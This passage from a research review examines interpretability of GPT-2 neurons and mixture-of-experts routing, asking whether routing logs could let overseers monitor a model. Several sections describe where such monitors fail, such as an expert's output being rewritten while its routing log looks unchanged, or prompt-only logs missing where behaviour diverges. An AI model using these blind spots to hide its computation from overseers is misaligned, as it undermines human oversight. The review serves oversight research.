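Balogh looked for knowledge in the other 3,040 neurons by using 160 prompts that can be completed with a fact. For each prompt, Balogh added up the neurons' contributions, starting with the largest, and checked whether the right token reached the top ten. The right token did so for 18 prompts, or 11 percent, and its median rank was around 1,900. The successes were mostly phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per", where the top token was "second". None of the 15 capital cities made the top ten. "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for France, although GPT-2 itself ranked it fifth.

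This result counts against the database analogy. If the 3,040 neurons were an encrypted database, combining them should have produced more than 18 facts. Balogh concludes that the layer mainly amplifies or weakens information that attention has already delivered. The model must then store the facts earlier, and the unread part of this layer consists of many small adjustments. These may be hard to interpret, but they don't store facts such as the capital of France.

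In 2022, Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older kind of language model, and took them to store individual facts. Their method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the probability of an answer. Balogh also applied it to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to the 27-neuron program, against 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the program's neurons each appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, which would be unlikely if they stored individual facts, since the prompts covered subjects as different as Paris and Jupiter.

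When Balogh zeroed the top 20 neurons for each prompt, the right answer's probability went up by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely moved for two and fell for one. Copying the neurons' activations from one country's prompt to another's did not transfer the capital in any of five attempts. These results are good evidence that, in this layer, a high attribution score can pick out neurons that suppress factual answers. Balogh searched only the last layer, where a model has the least need to retrieve facts, so the results don't show that the idea of knowledge neurons is wrong in general.

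### Where the two papers disagree

N2123 fires on 11.3 percent of tokens in the March paper and 70.9 percent in the April paper, at what looks like the same threshold of 0.1. Most of the gap probably comes from how the papers treat negative values. The March paper counts activations above 0.1, while the April paper counts absolute values above 0.1, so an activation of −0.15 also qualifies. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs, and a neuron whose activation is often near that minimum would often be off under the March rule but on under the April one.

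The consensus neurons shift as this explanation predicts. N2's rate rises from 78.3 to 88.4 percent, and the share of tokens with no consensus neuron on falls from 2.3 to 0.1 percent. But the explanation does not cover everything. In April, Balogh reports that N2123 exceeds 1.0 on 11.3 percent of tokens, compared with 6.2 percent in the March table. Balogh also describes a large cluster of activations near 0.3 in the April paper, which cannot be right if only 11.3 percent are above 0.1.

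The papers also differ on which layers have the structure. In March, Balogh found some form of it in six of the 12 layers, the first and the last five, with the number of consensus neurons growing from one to seven. In April, Balogh found nothing comparable before the last layer and called this "terminal crystallization". Both findings could be right, because Balogh looked for opposition between a few neurons in March and for groups of neurons that fire together in April.

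But the April search can't show that other layers lack the structure, because it missed the known structure in the last layer when Balogh ran the automatic version there. The highest overlap it found between neurons in that layer was 0.123, lower than the 0.384 it found one layer earlier. Only the neurons Balogh already knew about reached 0.998.

The most important disagreement is over whether the layer helps when all seven consensus neurons are on. Balogh reports that the layer raises the correct token's average probability by 0.014 when four are on, but lowers it by 0.004 with five and by 0.020 with seven. In the April data, 89 percent of tokens have at least five on, so by this measure the layer usually hurts prediction. Yet the March table shows that removing the layer worsens perplexity at every level of consensus, including by 10.1 percent when all seven are on.

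Both results can hold because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the model without the layer gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and the layer changes these to 0.8 and 0.01. The average probability falls from about 0.45 to 0.41, but perplexity improves from 33 to 11. GPT-2's training minimised the logarithmic measure, and on that measure the layer's effect never becomes harmful. At full consensus, the layer also moves 7,674 correct tokens into first place and 3,530 out of it. Balogh's suggestion that skipping the layer for these tokens would save computation and improve predictions therefore looks wrong.

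### How far to trust the labels

Balogh named the neurons' roles from the tokens that activate them most, and *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* warns that nobody has validated the names independently. Some of the descriptions changed within a month. N2 is said to respond to "general punctuation" in March and to the continuation of clauses in April. N2460's description changes from "content words" to words such as "into" and "per" in prepositional phrases. Function words like "a" and "the" are typical of tokens with no consensus in March but dominate the tokens with full consensus in April, perhaps because the new counting rule sorted the tokens differently.

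A third paper, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), gives a further reason for caution. Balogh trained simple classifiers to decide when a linear map could replace an MLP layer in GPT-2 Medium. At first they seemed to separate function words from content words, but that account did not hold up on other text. For 221 tokens that seemed to need nonlinear processing in one set of Wikipedia articles, the correlation with measurements of the same tokens was 0.04 in other Wikipedia articles and −0.06 in fiction. Balogh concluded that researchers should routinely test such labels on other collections of text. The 27 neurons in GPT-2 Small have not been tested this way, because both papers about them use only WikiText-103.

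One experiment did test the limits of the "exception handler" label. Balogh compared 15 pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled", which can mislead a reader into taking the vet as the object of "scratched". N2123's average activation was almost identical in the two versions, at 0.102 and 0.105, even though the second was usually harder for GPT-2 to predict, so the neuron evidently does not respond to every exception.

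The claim that the other 3,040 neurons are unreadable needs testing as much as the labels do. Balogh read neurons one at a time and did not try a sparse autoencoder on these, though the April paper suggests that as the natural next step. Cammarata's audits of a much larger dense model found one main job for most neurons, which is another reason to doubt that these 3,040 are unreadable in principle.

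### Neurons that set confidence

Earlier research offers a simpler account of part of the program. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied six "entropy neurons" in the same layer, and at least four of them (N2123, N2910, N584 and N2378) are on Balogh's list. Neither of Balogh's papers on this layer cites it.

Entropy neurons use a blind spot much like a router's. The matrix $W_U$, which turns the final hidden state $x$ into token scores, barely responds to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions. An entropy neuron adds a vector $b$ that lies almost entirely in these dimensions, so $W_U b \approx 0$. As with a router's blind directions, though, $b$ still increases the normalisation divisor, written here as $\sigma$. Leaving out small corrections, the scores become

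$$\frac{W_U(x+b)}{\sigma(x+b)} \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x+b)} \cdot \frac{W_U x}{\sigma(x)}.$$

The ranking stays the same, but the probability is spread more evenly across the candidates. If two candidates have scores of 4 and 2, the higher-scoring one gets 88 percent of their combined probability, and halving both scores reduces this to 73 percent.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average, both with the normalisation free to respond and with it held fixed. In GPT-2 Small, about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect disappeared when the normalisation was held fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work without normalisation and found that these neurons became inactive, as expected under this mechanism.

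This would help to explain why the Core supplies 54 percent of the output's size on exception tokens but only 0.2 percent of perplexity. Much of that output may point in directions to which the scoring matrix gives little weight. If so, "the" and "and" are faint traces rather than evidence of a reset mechanism. *VISIT* (2023) had already described a few similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They are always on, have unusually large output weights and seem to promote function words, yet probably change the final prediction little. The explanation doesn't fit the whole Core, since only two of its five neurons are known to be entropy neurons.

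It does identify a real control, but one that affects the model's confidence rather than which computation runs. N2378, which Balogh lists as suppressing wrong candidates, becomes more active when a passage repeats itself. When Stolfo and colleagues kept it from rising above its normal level during repeated passages, the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70 percent. An overseer who watched N2378 would learn something about how much the model is lowering its confidence, but nothing about what it is predicting.

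### Other dense models

The evidence for generality is strongest for confidence neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues also found in Llama 2 7B, Phi-2, Pythia and Gemma. In Pythia and Gemma, however, normalisation explains only 30 to 40 percent of their effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found another pattern in five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Medium and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common in the second half of the network, then are replaced at the very end by neurons that suppress particular tokens. Balogh's Differentiators fit that pattern.

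These neurons have at most a small influence on whether a model uses its stored knowledge. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese" and asked them to complete the same sentence. They replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with their averages. Among prompts that the model had answered from stored knowledge, 0.4 percent switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2 percent when they did the same to random neurons. Among prompts where its answer had matched neither its stored knowledge nor the false statement, 2.5 percent switched, compared with 0.3 percent for random neurons.

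The 27-neuron program has no such support. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports that the pattern does not replicate cleanly in GPT-2 Medium and Large, but the experiment could not have shown whether it does. Balogh looked at neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and neuron 2,123 in one model has no connection to neuron 2,123 in another. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh also examined layer 11, which is halfway through the network, while the April paper predicts the structure only in a model's last layer. No independent team appears to have repeated the analysis. Balogh raises the possibility that sharp switching occurs because a small model's layers are too narrow for smoother solutions. If so, the pattern would be of little use for overseeing large models.

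There is better evidence that dense layers contain something like hidden experts. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) trained small MoE networks to imitate the middle MLP layer of three dense models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. For two of the models, an MoE imitation sometimes matched an ordinary MLP with eight times as many active neurons. The advantage vanished when Boix-Adsera replaced the real hidden states with random ones with the same mean and covariance. The structure therefore depends on how trained models represent text, and Boix-Adsera attributes it to hidden states that combine only a few directions at a time.

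This is evidence that a dense layer uses only a small part of itself for each token, but not that a person could read how that part is selected. The router belongs to the imitation, and the original layer may have no equivalent. The imitations also had 10,000 or 100,000 experts of one neuron each, so a list of their selections would be far longer than Balogh's program. More encouragingly for anyone hoping to find a compact selector, the imitation of Pythia-410M generally worked better when its router could use at most 256 of the 1,024 dimensions, though Boix-Adsera does not know why.

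Other researchers have grouped the neurons of dense models directly. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) cites earlier work that found clusters of neurons behaving like experts, and reports a small set of neurons that stay highly active across very different tasks. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10 to 20 modules. A language model summarizes the texts that activate each module, and the summaries suggest the module's function, such as algorithmic programming or creative writing. Labels like these describe the subject or style of a text, so a monitor that read them would get information about content but not about what had selected the module.

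Balogh's division may transfer even less well to MoE models, whose neurons seem easier to read. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons inside experts are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense layers, and suggests that whole experts could be the unit of analysis because each processes only a restricted range of tokens.

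## What routing records mean across mixture-of-experts models

An entry in a routing log records only which expert ran at which layer, such as expert 17 at layer 12. To use the log for oversight, a person has to know what that choice means. The teams that studied this in 2026 reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they examined different things, from single neurons to whole expert paths.

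### Paths that follow meaning

The case for readable routing rests mainly on the work of Ye and colleagues. They collected 500 colons from texts that language models had written for the study. Some colons marked a type in program code ("a: int"), some introduced a list, and some separated hours from minutes. For each colon, they traced the top-scoring expert through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths form three visibly distinct groups, even though the token is identical in all three uses. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, compared the uses over 32 of those layers and found different experts at 26 of them. A monitor with access only to the path could therefore probably tell a clock time from a type annotation. However, the surrounding texts also differ a great deal, so some of the separation may reflect the contrast between program code and a meeting schedule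 rather than the colon's role.

Ye and colleagues then looked for similar groupings without choosing a token in advance. They ran about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through gpt-oss-20b and grouped those with the same top-scoring expert at every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "Exhibition", "Showcase" and the Chinese word for an exhibition. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese term for blood lipids and "grasa", the Spanish word for fat. They found thousands of similarly coherent groups but do not report what share of all tokens belonged to one. Nine layers of 32 experts allow $32^9$ paths, or about 35 trillion, so many tokens may share their path with no other token in the sample.

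Ye and colleagues describe these groups as sharing a "semantic function", but most people would call subjects such as exhibitions and nutrients content. A path therefore reveals some content, though only coarsely. An overseer could learn from it that a token names something nutritional, but not whether it names sugar or cholesterol. A pesticide and a nerve agent could likewise fall into the same group.

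Other models show related patterns. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds paths that mainly process punctuation, people's names, verbs such as "said", or expressions of time. These paths appear even when each layer's router works independently, as in an ordinary MoE. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" shared 14 percent of its experts at the first two routing steps and 33 percent at the third, although this is one pair of phrases in a purpose-built model. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues found that the word "apple" used mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code at the first layer, but shared fewer in later layers.

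Some mixture-of-experts models route different subjects through the same experts. For each of six concepts, Athmaram and colleagues traced a path by taking the expert that the concept's words most often shared at each layer. All six paths were distinct in Qwen3-30B-A3B and in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, but only five were distinct in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and three in Qwen1.5-MoE. Yet words within a concept shared an expert most often in Qwen1.5-MoE, at 86 percent compared with 64 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A high rate of sharing within a concept can therefore simply reflect many subjects using the same expert.

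To find out where the groupings come from, Ye and colleagues separately clustered the router-visible part of gpt-oss-20b's hidden states, the router-blind part and the whole hidden state, using 32 clusters at each layer. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same cluster at every layer from 8 to 16, sampled 100 groups from each of the three clusterings and had an automated rater discard any without a clear theme. Ten tokens drawn from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole hidden state.

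At least 95 percent of the groups passed the rater in all three versions. The blind groups were easy to label because most consisted of one repeated token. The experiment therefore shows that the visible part is more abstract, since it groups different words by meaning. It does not show that the visible part is easier to read, even though Ye and colleagues call its clusters "substantially more monosemantic".

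### What the visible and blind parts predict

Ye and colleagues also trained probes on each part of the hidden state to predict the top-scoring expert at the same layer and at the next one. The approximate accuracies across their six models were:

| Part the probe reads | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65–75% |

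The 99 percent accuracy from the visible part is a check on the method, because the router computes its choice from that part alone. The blind part cannot affect the choice at its own layer, but it correlates with the visible part closely enough to predict that choice 67 percent of the time.

Ye and colleagues conclude from the right-hand column that the model makes a new control signal at every layer out of content that earlier routers ignored. Their claim that the visible part contains "almost no information" about the next choice is too strong, because guessing evenly among 32 to 128 experts would be right only 1 to 3 percent of the time, far below 35 percent. The blind part also gives a probe many more dimensions to use.

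Labzin and colleagues show that some of the apparent change between layers is a matter of coordinates. Each router reads its own set of directions, so the same information can look unrelated from one layer to the next. They took the router-visible states of the same tokens at every layer and rotated each layer's states to match the others as closely as possible. They then fitted a single linear rule that predicts the state at any layer from the state before it. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for:

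| Model | One rule, before alignment | One rule, after alignment | A separate rule for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| OLMoE | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-tiny | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| IBM model with shared experts | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

After alignment, the single rule keeps 79 to 90 percent of the separate rules' predictive power. Almost all of the gain from alignment disappears when Labzin and colleagues shuffle which tokens correspond, so rotation alone does not produce it.

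Labzin and colleagues tested whether the general similarity of hidden states in neighbouring layers could explain the result, without any special role for routing. For comparison, they took an equal number of directions along which the hidden state varies most. These were easier to predict from layer to layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.79 to 0.86 against 0.37 to 0.54 for the visible part, but they recovered only 40 to 80 percent of the selected experts, while the visible part recovered about 99 percent. When the researchers fed predicted states to five consecutive routers in Granite, the model's loss rose by 0.007, compared with 0.112 for predictions made without alignment. Errors grew over longer stretches, reaching 0.30 over ten routers in Phi-tiny.

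A common set of coordinates could eventually let a person reuse a label from one layer at another. However, Labzin and colleagues have not labeled any of the directions, and all their text came from Wikipedia. Their results also suggest that a very short summary of the control signal would lose much of the information about which experts are selected. In OLMoE, the two leading directions were the most predictable, but predictions made from them recovered only 32 percent of the selected experts, compared with 70 percent for all 63 directions.

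Ye and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, probes that saw only the 2 percent of coordinates with the largest average size predicted the top-scoring expert about half the time, while probes that saw a random 2 percent were right 1 to 3 percent of the time. They call these coordinates "causally sufficient" to drive routing, but the probes' accuracy shows only that the coordinates predict it.

In all six models, probes for language, token identity and position in the text did better on the blind part than on the visible part, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. This is compatible with Nuriyev and Kulp's finding that a decoder can recover most of a text from expert choices alone. Even a simpler decoder that looked at one token's choices at a time got 63.1 percent of tokens right. Both decoders used all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b, including the first and last, where Ye and colleagues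 also find surface features in the visible part. Weak clues from many layers can also add up. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure how much text the middle layers alone would reveal, so a log of those layers might still reveal the wording.

### One expert, many topics

*RouterInterp* found that experts in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE typically respond to a mixture of subjects, although a common expectation was that each would specialise in one, such as medical text or mathematics. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 SAE features that best predicted its selection and sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert with a single specialty would all fall into one cluster, and randomly assigned features would fall into about 16.6. The actual averages were 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so the features of one expert have slightly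 more in common than chance would produce. One expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

*RouterInterp* offers two explanations. Unrelated topics seldom appear together, so they interfere little when they share an expert. Load balancing may also push a router to spread each subject's tokens across all the experts, particularly if each training batch covers few subjects. This pressure may be weak in OLMoE, because its batches contained 4 million tokens each.

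The researchers then had a language model describe each expert on the basis of its 45 most influential features, and tested whether the description was any use. A second language model read it beside 100 passages with some tokens highlighted. In 15 of the passages, the expert had processed the highlighted tokens. In the other 85, the expert had never run and the highlights were random. The second model had to pick out the passages that fitted the description, and its score was

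$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of the chosen passages that were correct and recall is the share of the 15 that it found. The average score for gpt-oss-20b was 0.49, against 0.30 for an older method that lists the 100 tokens most often sent to an expert. Choosing every passage would score 0.26, so the older method was hardly better than no description at all. A score of 0.49 is a real improvement but still modest. It corresponds roughly to finding ten of the 15 passages and wrongly choosing 16 others. In OLMoE, the new method scored 0.60 and the older one 0.34.

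Routers were easier to predict than to explain. On a different test, a classifier that used the SAE features directly reached an $F_1$ of 0.73 in gpt-oss-20b. Even the verbal explanations require first reading what the model represents, because they rely on features from SAEs that describe each layer's hidden state with a dictionary of 131,072 entries. These features predicted routing less well where the SAE reconstructed the hidden state poorly.

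*The Expert Strikes Back* reports much better descriptions, with scores above 0.8 for most experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. A language model labeled each expert in one sentence, based on the 20 passages in which the expert added most to the residual stream. According to these labels, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

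The main difference between the two studies is in their tests. Both label whole experts, so the unit of analysis cannot explain the large gap in their scores. *The Expert Strikes Back* used ten positive and ten negative passages per expert and drew the positives from the expert's strongest contributions. Marking every passage as positive would score 0.67 on that test. *RouterInterp* applied its own test to the same labelling method, which scored 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE, where 19 percent of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. A label can describe an expert's strongest contributions and still miss most of the times the router selects it. A routing-only monitor works from those selections, so the harder test is closer to its situation.

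The labels in *The Expert Strikes Back* predict how experts behave on text beyond the passages used to write the labels. For 30 experts in OLMoE, the researchers had a language model write sentences that each expert should help complete if its label was right. For example, one expert should run on "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out about 80 percent of the time.

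A path can have a single topic even when each expert on it handles several. Suppose a token visits an expert that handles preprocessor directives and spices, and then one that handles spices and perfumes. The token is probably a spice, although neither expert is specific to spices. *RouterInterp* itself suggests that paths may be easier to interpret than experts, so its disagreement with Ye and colleagues here is mostly about which of the two to label. A team could label all 768 experts in gpt-oss-20b, but there are too many combinations of them to label every path. Ye and colleagues also did not test descriptions of paths on new passages, so their claim that paths are readable has no score to compare with 0.49.

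### Neurons inside the experts

Overseeing a model through its control logic assumes that the control logic is easier to read than the content. *The Expert Strikes Back* gives some reason to doubt this for MoE models. Researchers searched 12 models for neurons that detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of code. For each concept, they selected the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a probe on only those neurons. In dense models, a probe on one neuron often did poorly and improved with more neurons, whereas in MoE models one neuron was often nearly enough.

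Total size does not seem to explain the gap. OLMoE outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that run a smaller share of their experts also tended to do better. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 percent.

The comparison favours MoE models in two ways, however. First, the researchers report the best result from any layer and any expert. In OLMoE, that is the best of 1,024 experts, while a dense model has only one candidate per layer. Second, they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. This is reasonable, because an expert does nothing with other tokens, but it means that the router has already done some of the work of separating tokens that involve the concept from those that don't. Routing can also unbalance the sample. If nine in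 ten of the tokens reaching an expert involve the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" scores 0.95.

If the result holds, it fits well with *RouterInterp*, because the two studies measure different units. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, and each neuron could serve a single function while the expert as a whole serves hundreds. In that case, much of the content inside an MoE model would be easier to label than the routing choices that lead to it. A routing-only monitor could not use those labels, because it has no access to the neurons. A person reading the neurons would also need to know the route, since a neuron that responds to only one kind of token among those its expert receives might respond to many other kinds if they were routed there.

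### The same question, different experts

Wang and colleagues make the strongest case that routing is not readable. They took 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 mathematics competition questions and recorded which experts three MoE models used to process each one. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the processing. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either.

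Two solutions to the same question by different models had an overlap of about 60 percent, no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different questions. (Two sets of equal size with a 60 percent overlap share three quarters of their members.) Repeated solutions by the same model to the same question overlapped considerably more. Expert use therefore depended on which model wrote the solution at least as much as on the problem, perhaps because each model has its own way of setting out an argument. An overseer could not rely on expert use to identify the problem.

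This does not refute the findings about paths. A path consists of which experts processed a token and in what order, and adding up expert use over a whole solution discards both. Two solutions could use similar sets of experts but combine them very differently.

Wang and colleagues' more general objection, that routing is at least as hard to understand as the hidden state, applies to both units. Ye and colleagues agree that the hidden state determines the route. The remaining dispute is whether people can understand how routers group hidden states. Ye and colleagues found coherent groups in ordinary web text and in the middle layers of one model, while the mathematics solutions could run to thousands of tokens of reasoning. Neither team tested whether paths stay readable through reasoning of that length, where an overseer would most need to read them.

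The timing of a record also matters. Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain one concept in plain language and in mathematical language. While the model read the prompts, expert use was nearly identical within each pair. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompt records indicated which pairs would diverge.

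In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts used almost the same experts. A very hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon differed little in expert use until the model began to answer the question. When Wang and colleagues removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, the model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10 percent, but it rose much more when answers were included. They suspect that the later layers are already preparing the standard tokens with which gpt-oss-20b begins every answer. Two findings support this: the convergence weakened when they removed the chat formatting, and they found nothing comparable in a model that does not write out its reasoning first. A monitor that logged only prompts would collect little useful information from such layers and would miss the point at which expert use begins to differ.

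This effect may also explain some of the evidence that experts do not specialise by subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured routing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the leading experts for any two domains overlapped by about 87 percent on average. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30 and 70 percent of the routing weight. But they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. That token may belong to the answer format whatever the subject, and the model is about to choose among the same few letters. The leading experts could therefore overlap heavily there even if routing earlier in the question depends on the subject. Their case study suggests that it does, since words such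 as "Which" and "the" repeatedly went to the same few experts in at least three of the nine domains, while specialist terms were spread over many others.

Even a correct label for a route would not show that the token needed that computation. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes that four MoE models chose with sampled alternatives that used the same amount of computation. It scored each route by the probability it gave to the next token in a correct chain of reasoning. The router chose well where the model was confident. On the uncertain tokens that decide hard problems, the router's preference did not predict which route would work best, and better routes consistently existed. An overseer who inferred what a difficult step required from the chosen experts would therefore often be wrong.

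## Experiments that change the route or the content separately

Routing logs cannot show whether the choice of experts affects the output, because in ordinary use the route and the content change together. A token about religion has a hidden state that reflects that topic and also goes to particular experts, and either could be responsible for the next word. Researchers can separate the two by changing one at a time. They can send a token to different experts while keeping its hidden state the same, and if the output changes, the route has an effect of its own. They can also change the hidden state while keeping the experts the same, and if behaviour changes, a monitor that reads only the routing could miss it. A model can show both effects, and experiments from 2026 suggest that both occur.

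### Forcing a token onto another route

Athmaram and colleagues changed the route in Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a target path, they ran a few example tokens through the model and, at each layer, picked the expert that most often scored highest. During generation, they added 8 to that expert's router score, and the router chose the other seven experts as usual.

Athmaram and colleagues began with the colons that Ye and colleagues had traced. After a colon that introduces a type in Python code, the model normally writes something like "int = 0". Forcing the colon onto the clock-time path over 32 layers raised the share of digits in the output from 0.087 to 0.792, while forcing it onto a random path lowered the share to 0.018. Athmaram and colleagues report a 44-fold increase, but that figure compares the clock-time path with the random path. Compared with the unmodified model, the increase is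 about ninefold. None of the four steered outputs they print is a clock time (one is "188108824081"), so the path seems to make the model write digits rather than times.

Steering only the first token raised the digit share to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60, because each digit the model outputs makes another more likely.

A path for a subject had a much weaker effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from 20 Chinese words and forced it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as on a random path, and words on a second list, not used in designing the experiment, became 12.4 times as probable. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the effect was not simply a repetition of the words used to build the path. Yet the generated text barely changed. Athmaram and colleagues suggest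 that religion words, unlike digits, do not reinforce themselves. The low probability of religion words may be enough to explain the result. It rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 percent per token, and at that rate only about 15 percent of 20-token passages would contain one.

Of nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly to steering and law weakly, while medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor the distinctiveness of their hidden states explained why some concepts responded more than others. Some paths promoted the wrong subject. The nature path made religion words more likely and nature words less likely, so a person who labelled it from the tokens that use it would have predicted its effect wrongly.

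### How much is the expert, and how much is the force?

Adding 8 to an expert's score multiplies its softmax weight relative to the others by $e^8$, or about 3,000. A top-scoring expert in this model normally has a weight of about 0.42, but the forced expert had about 0.96, which left 0.04 for the other seven combined. The intervention therefore added a new expert and also took almost all the weight away from the experts that the router had chosen.

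To see how much this mattered, Athmaram and colleagues inserted the religion expert at lower weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, religion words were still 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 1.44 to 9.82, and the increase on the second word list was not statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Inserting random experts did not make religion words more probable at any weight tested. Which expert is inserted clearly matters, but probably less in normal operation than the main experiment suggests.

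They also tried the reverse by removing one expert that the model had selected by itself and comparing the result with removing a similar expert from outside the path. On religion prompts, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Other experts may have compensated, and nobody has yet tried removing a whole path. So there is good evidence that forcing a path can push a model towards a subject, but no evidence that the model depends on that path when it raises the subject on its own.

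The results were weaker in other architectures. In Qwen1.5-MoE, religion words became 3.2 times as probable as on a random path. In OLMoE they became 1.3 times as probable, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite they became less probable. Steering worked better in Qwen1.5-MoE, where several concepts share a path, than in OLMoE, where none do. This doesn't fit well with Athmaram and colleagues' argument that steering works where a concept has a path to itself.

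Part of the difference between models comes from how they weight their selected experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales these weights to add up to 1, but OLMoE does not, so the added score more than doubled the total weight of OLMoE's experts. After Athmaram and colleagues corrected for this, the clock-time path raised OLMoE's digit share from 0.04 to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The religion path still did not raise religion words above their normal level.

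### A model built to be steered

Changing the route has the clearest effects in a small model that Ternovtsii and Bilak designed for the purpose and describe in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Each of its eight layers has 1,024 tiny experts. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and writes one direction back, so a person can label it by checking which words its output makes more likely. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest to each token.

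Ternovtsii and Bilak moved tokens towards an expert associated with words such as "before" and "after". Over 44 prompts, the probability of time words rose by a median of 321 percent, to about four times its starting value. Preventing the router from choosing one geographic expert cut the probability of geographic words by 23 percent. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak comparison. The model runs only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts on each token, so it would seldom have used the blocked one anyway.

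Another experiment left the router alone and rewrote what the geographic expert adds to the hidden state. This cut the probability of geographic words by 46 percent on relevant prompts and had no effect on other prompts. The router at that layer still chose the same expert, so a log of its choices would have shown the geographic expert in use but not the change in its output. An expert's label is therefore reliable only if the expert's weights have stayed the same since it was labeled.

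The model has at most 84 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia text. Although its experts are simple, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15 percent of them to be clear specialists. They found that ordinary routers allow similar steering at this size, so the unusual router mainly makes the right expert easier to find.

### When a different route matters

Forcing an expert to run at one layer changes the hidden state that every later layer receives. Athmaram and colleagues' claim that each expert receives the same input whether or not they steer is therefore strictly true only at the first steered layer. When they compared alternative routes, Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the experts for one token at one layer.

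Researchers tried 32 alternative sets of eight experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B for each token of a correct solution to a mathematics problem. For 79 percent of tokens, the alternatives gave the right next token an average probability above 90 percent, so it hardly mattered which set ran. For another 7 percent, the average was 50 percent or less. On these tokens, the model's own route gave the right token a probability of 40.2 percent, and the best alternative gave it 60.6 percent. Taking the best of 32 routes exaggerates the typical difference, but the choice of experts clearly had more influence on these tokens. Many differences between two expert logs will therefore not matter, and those that do are likely to occur where the model's prediction is uncertain.

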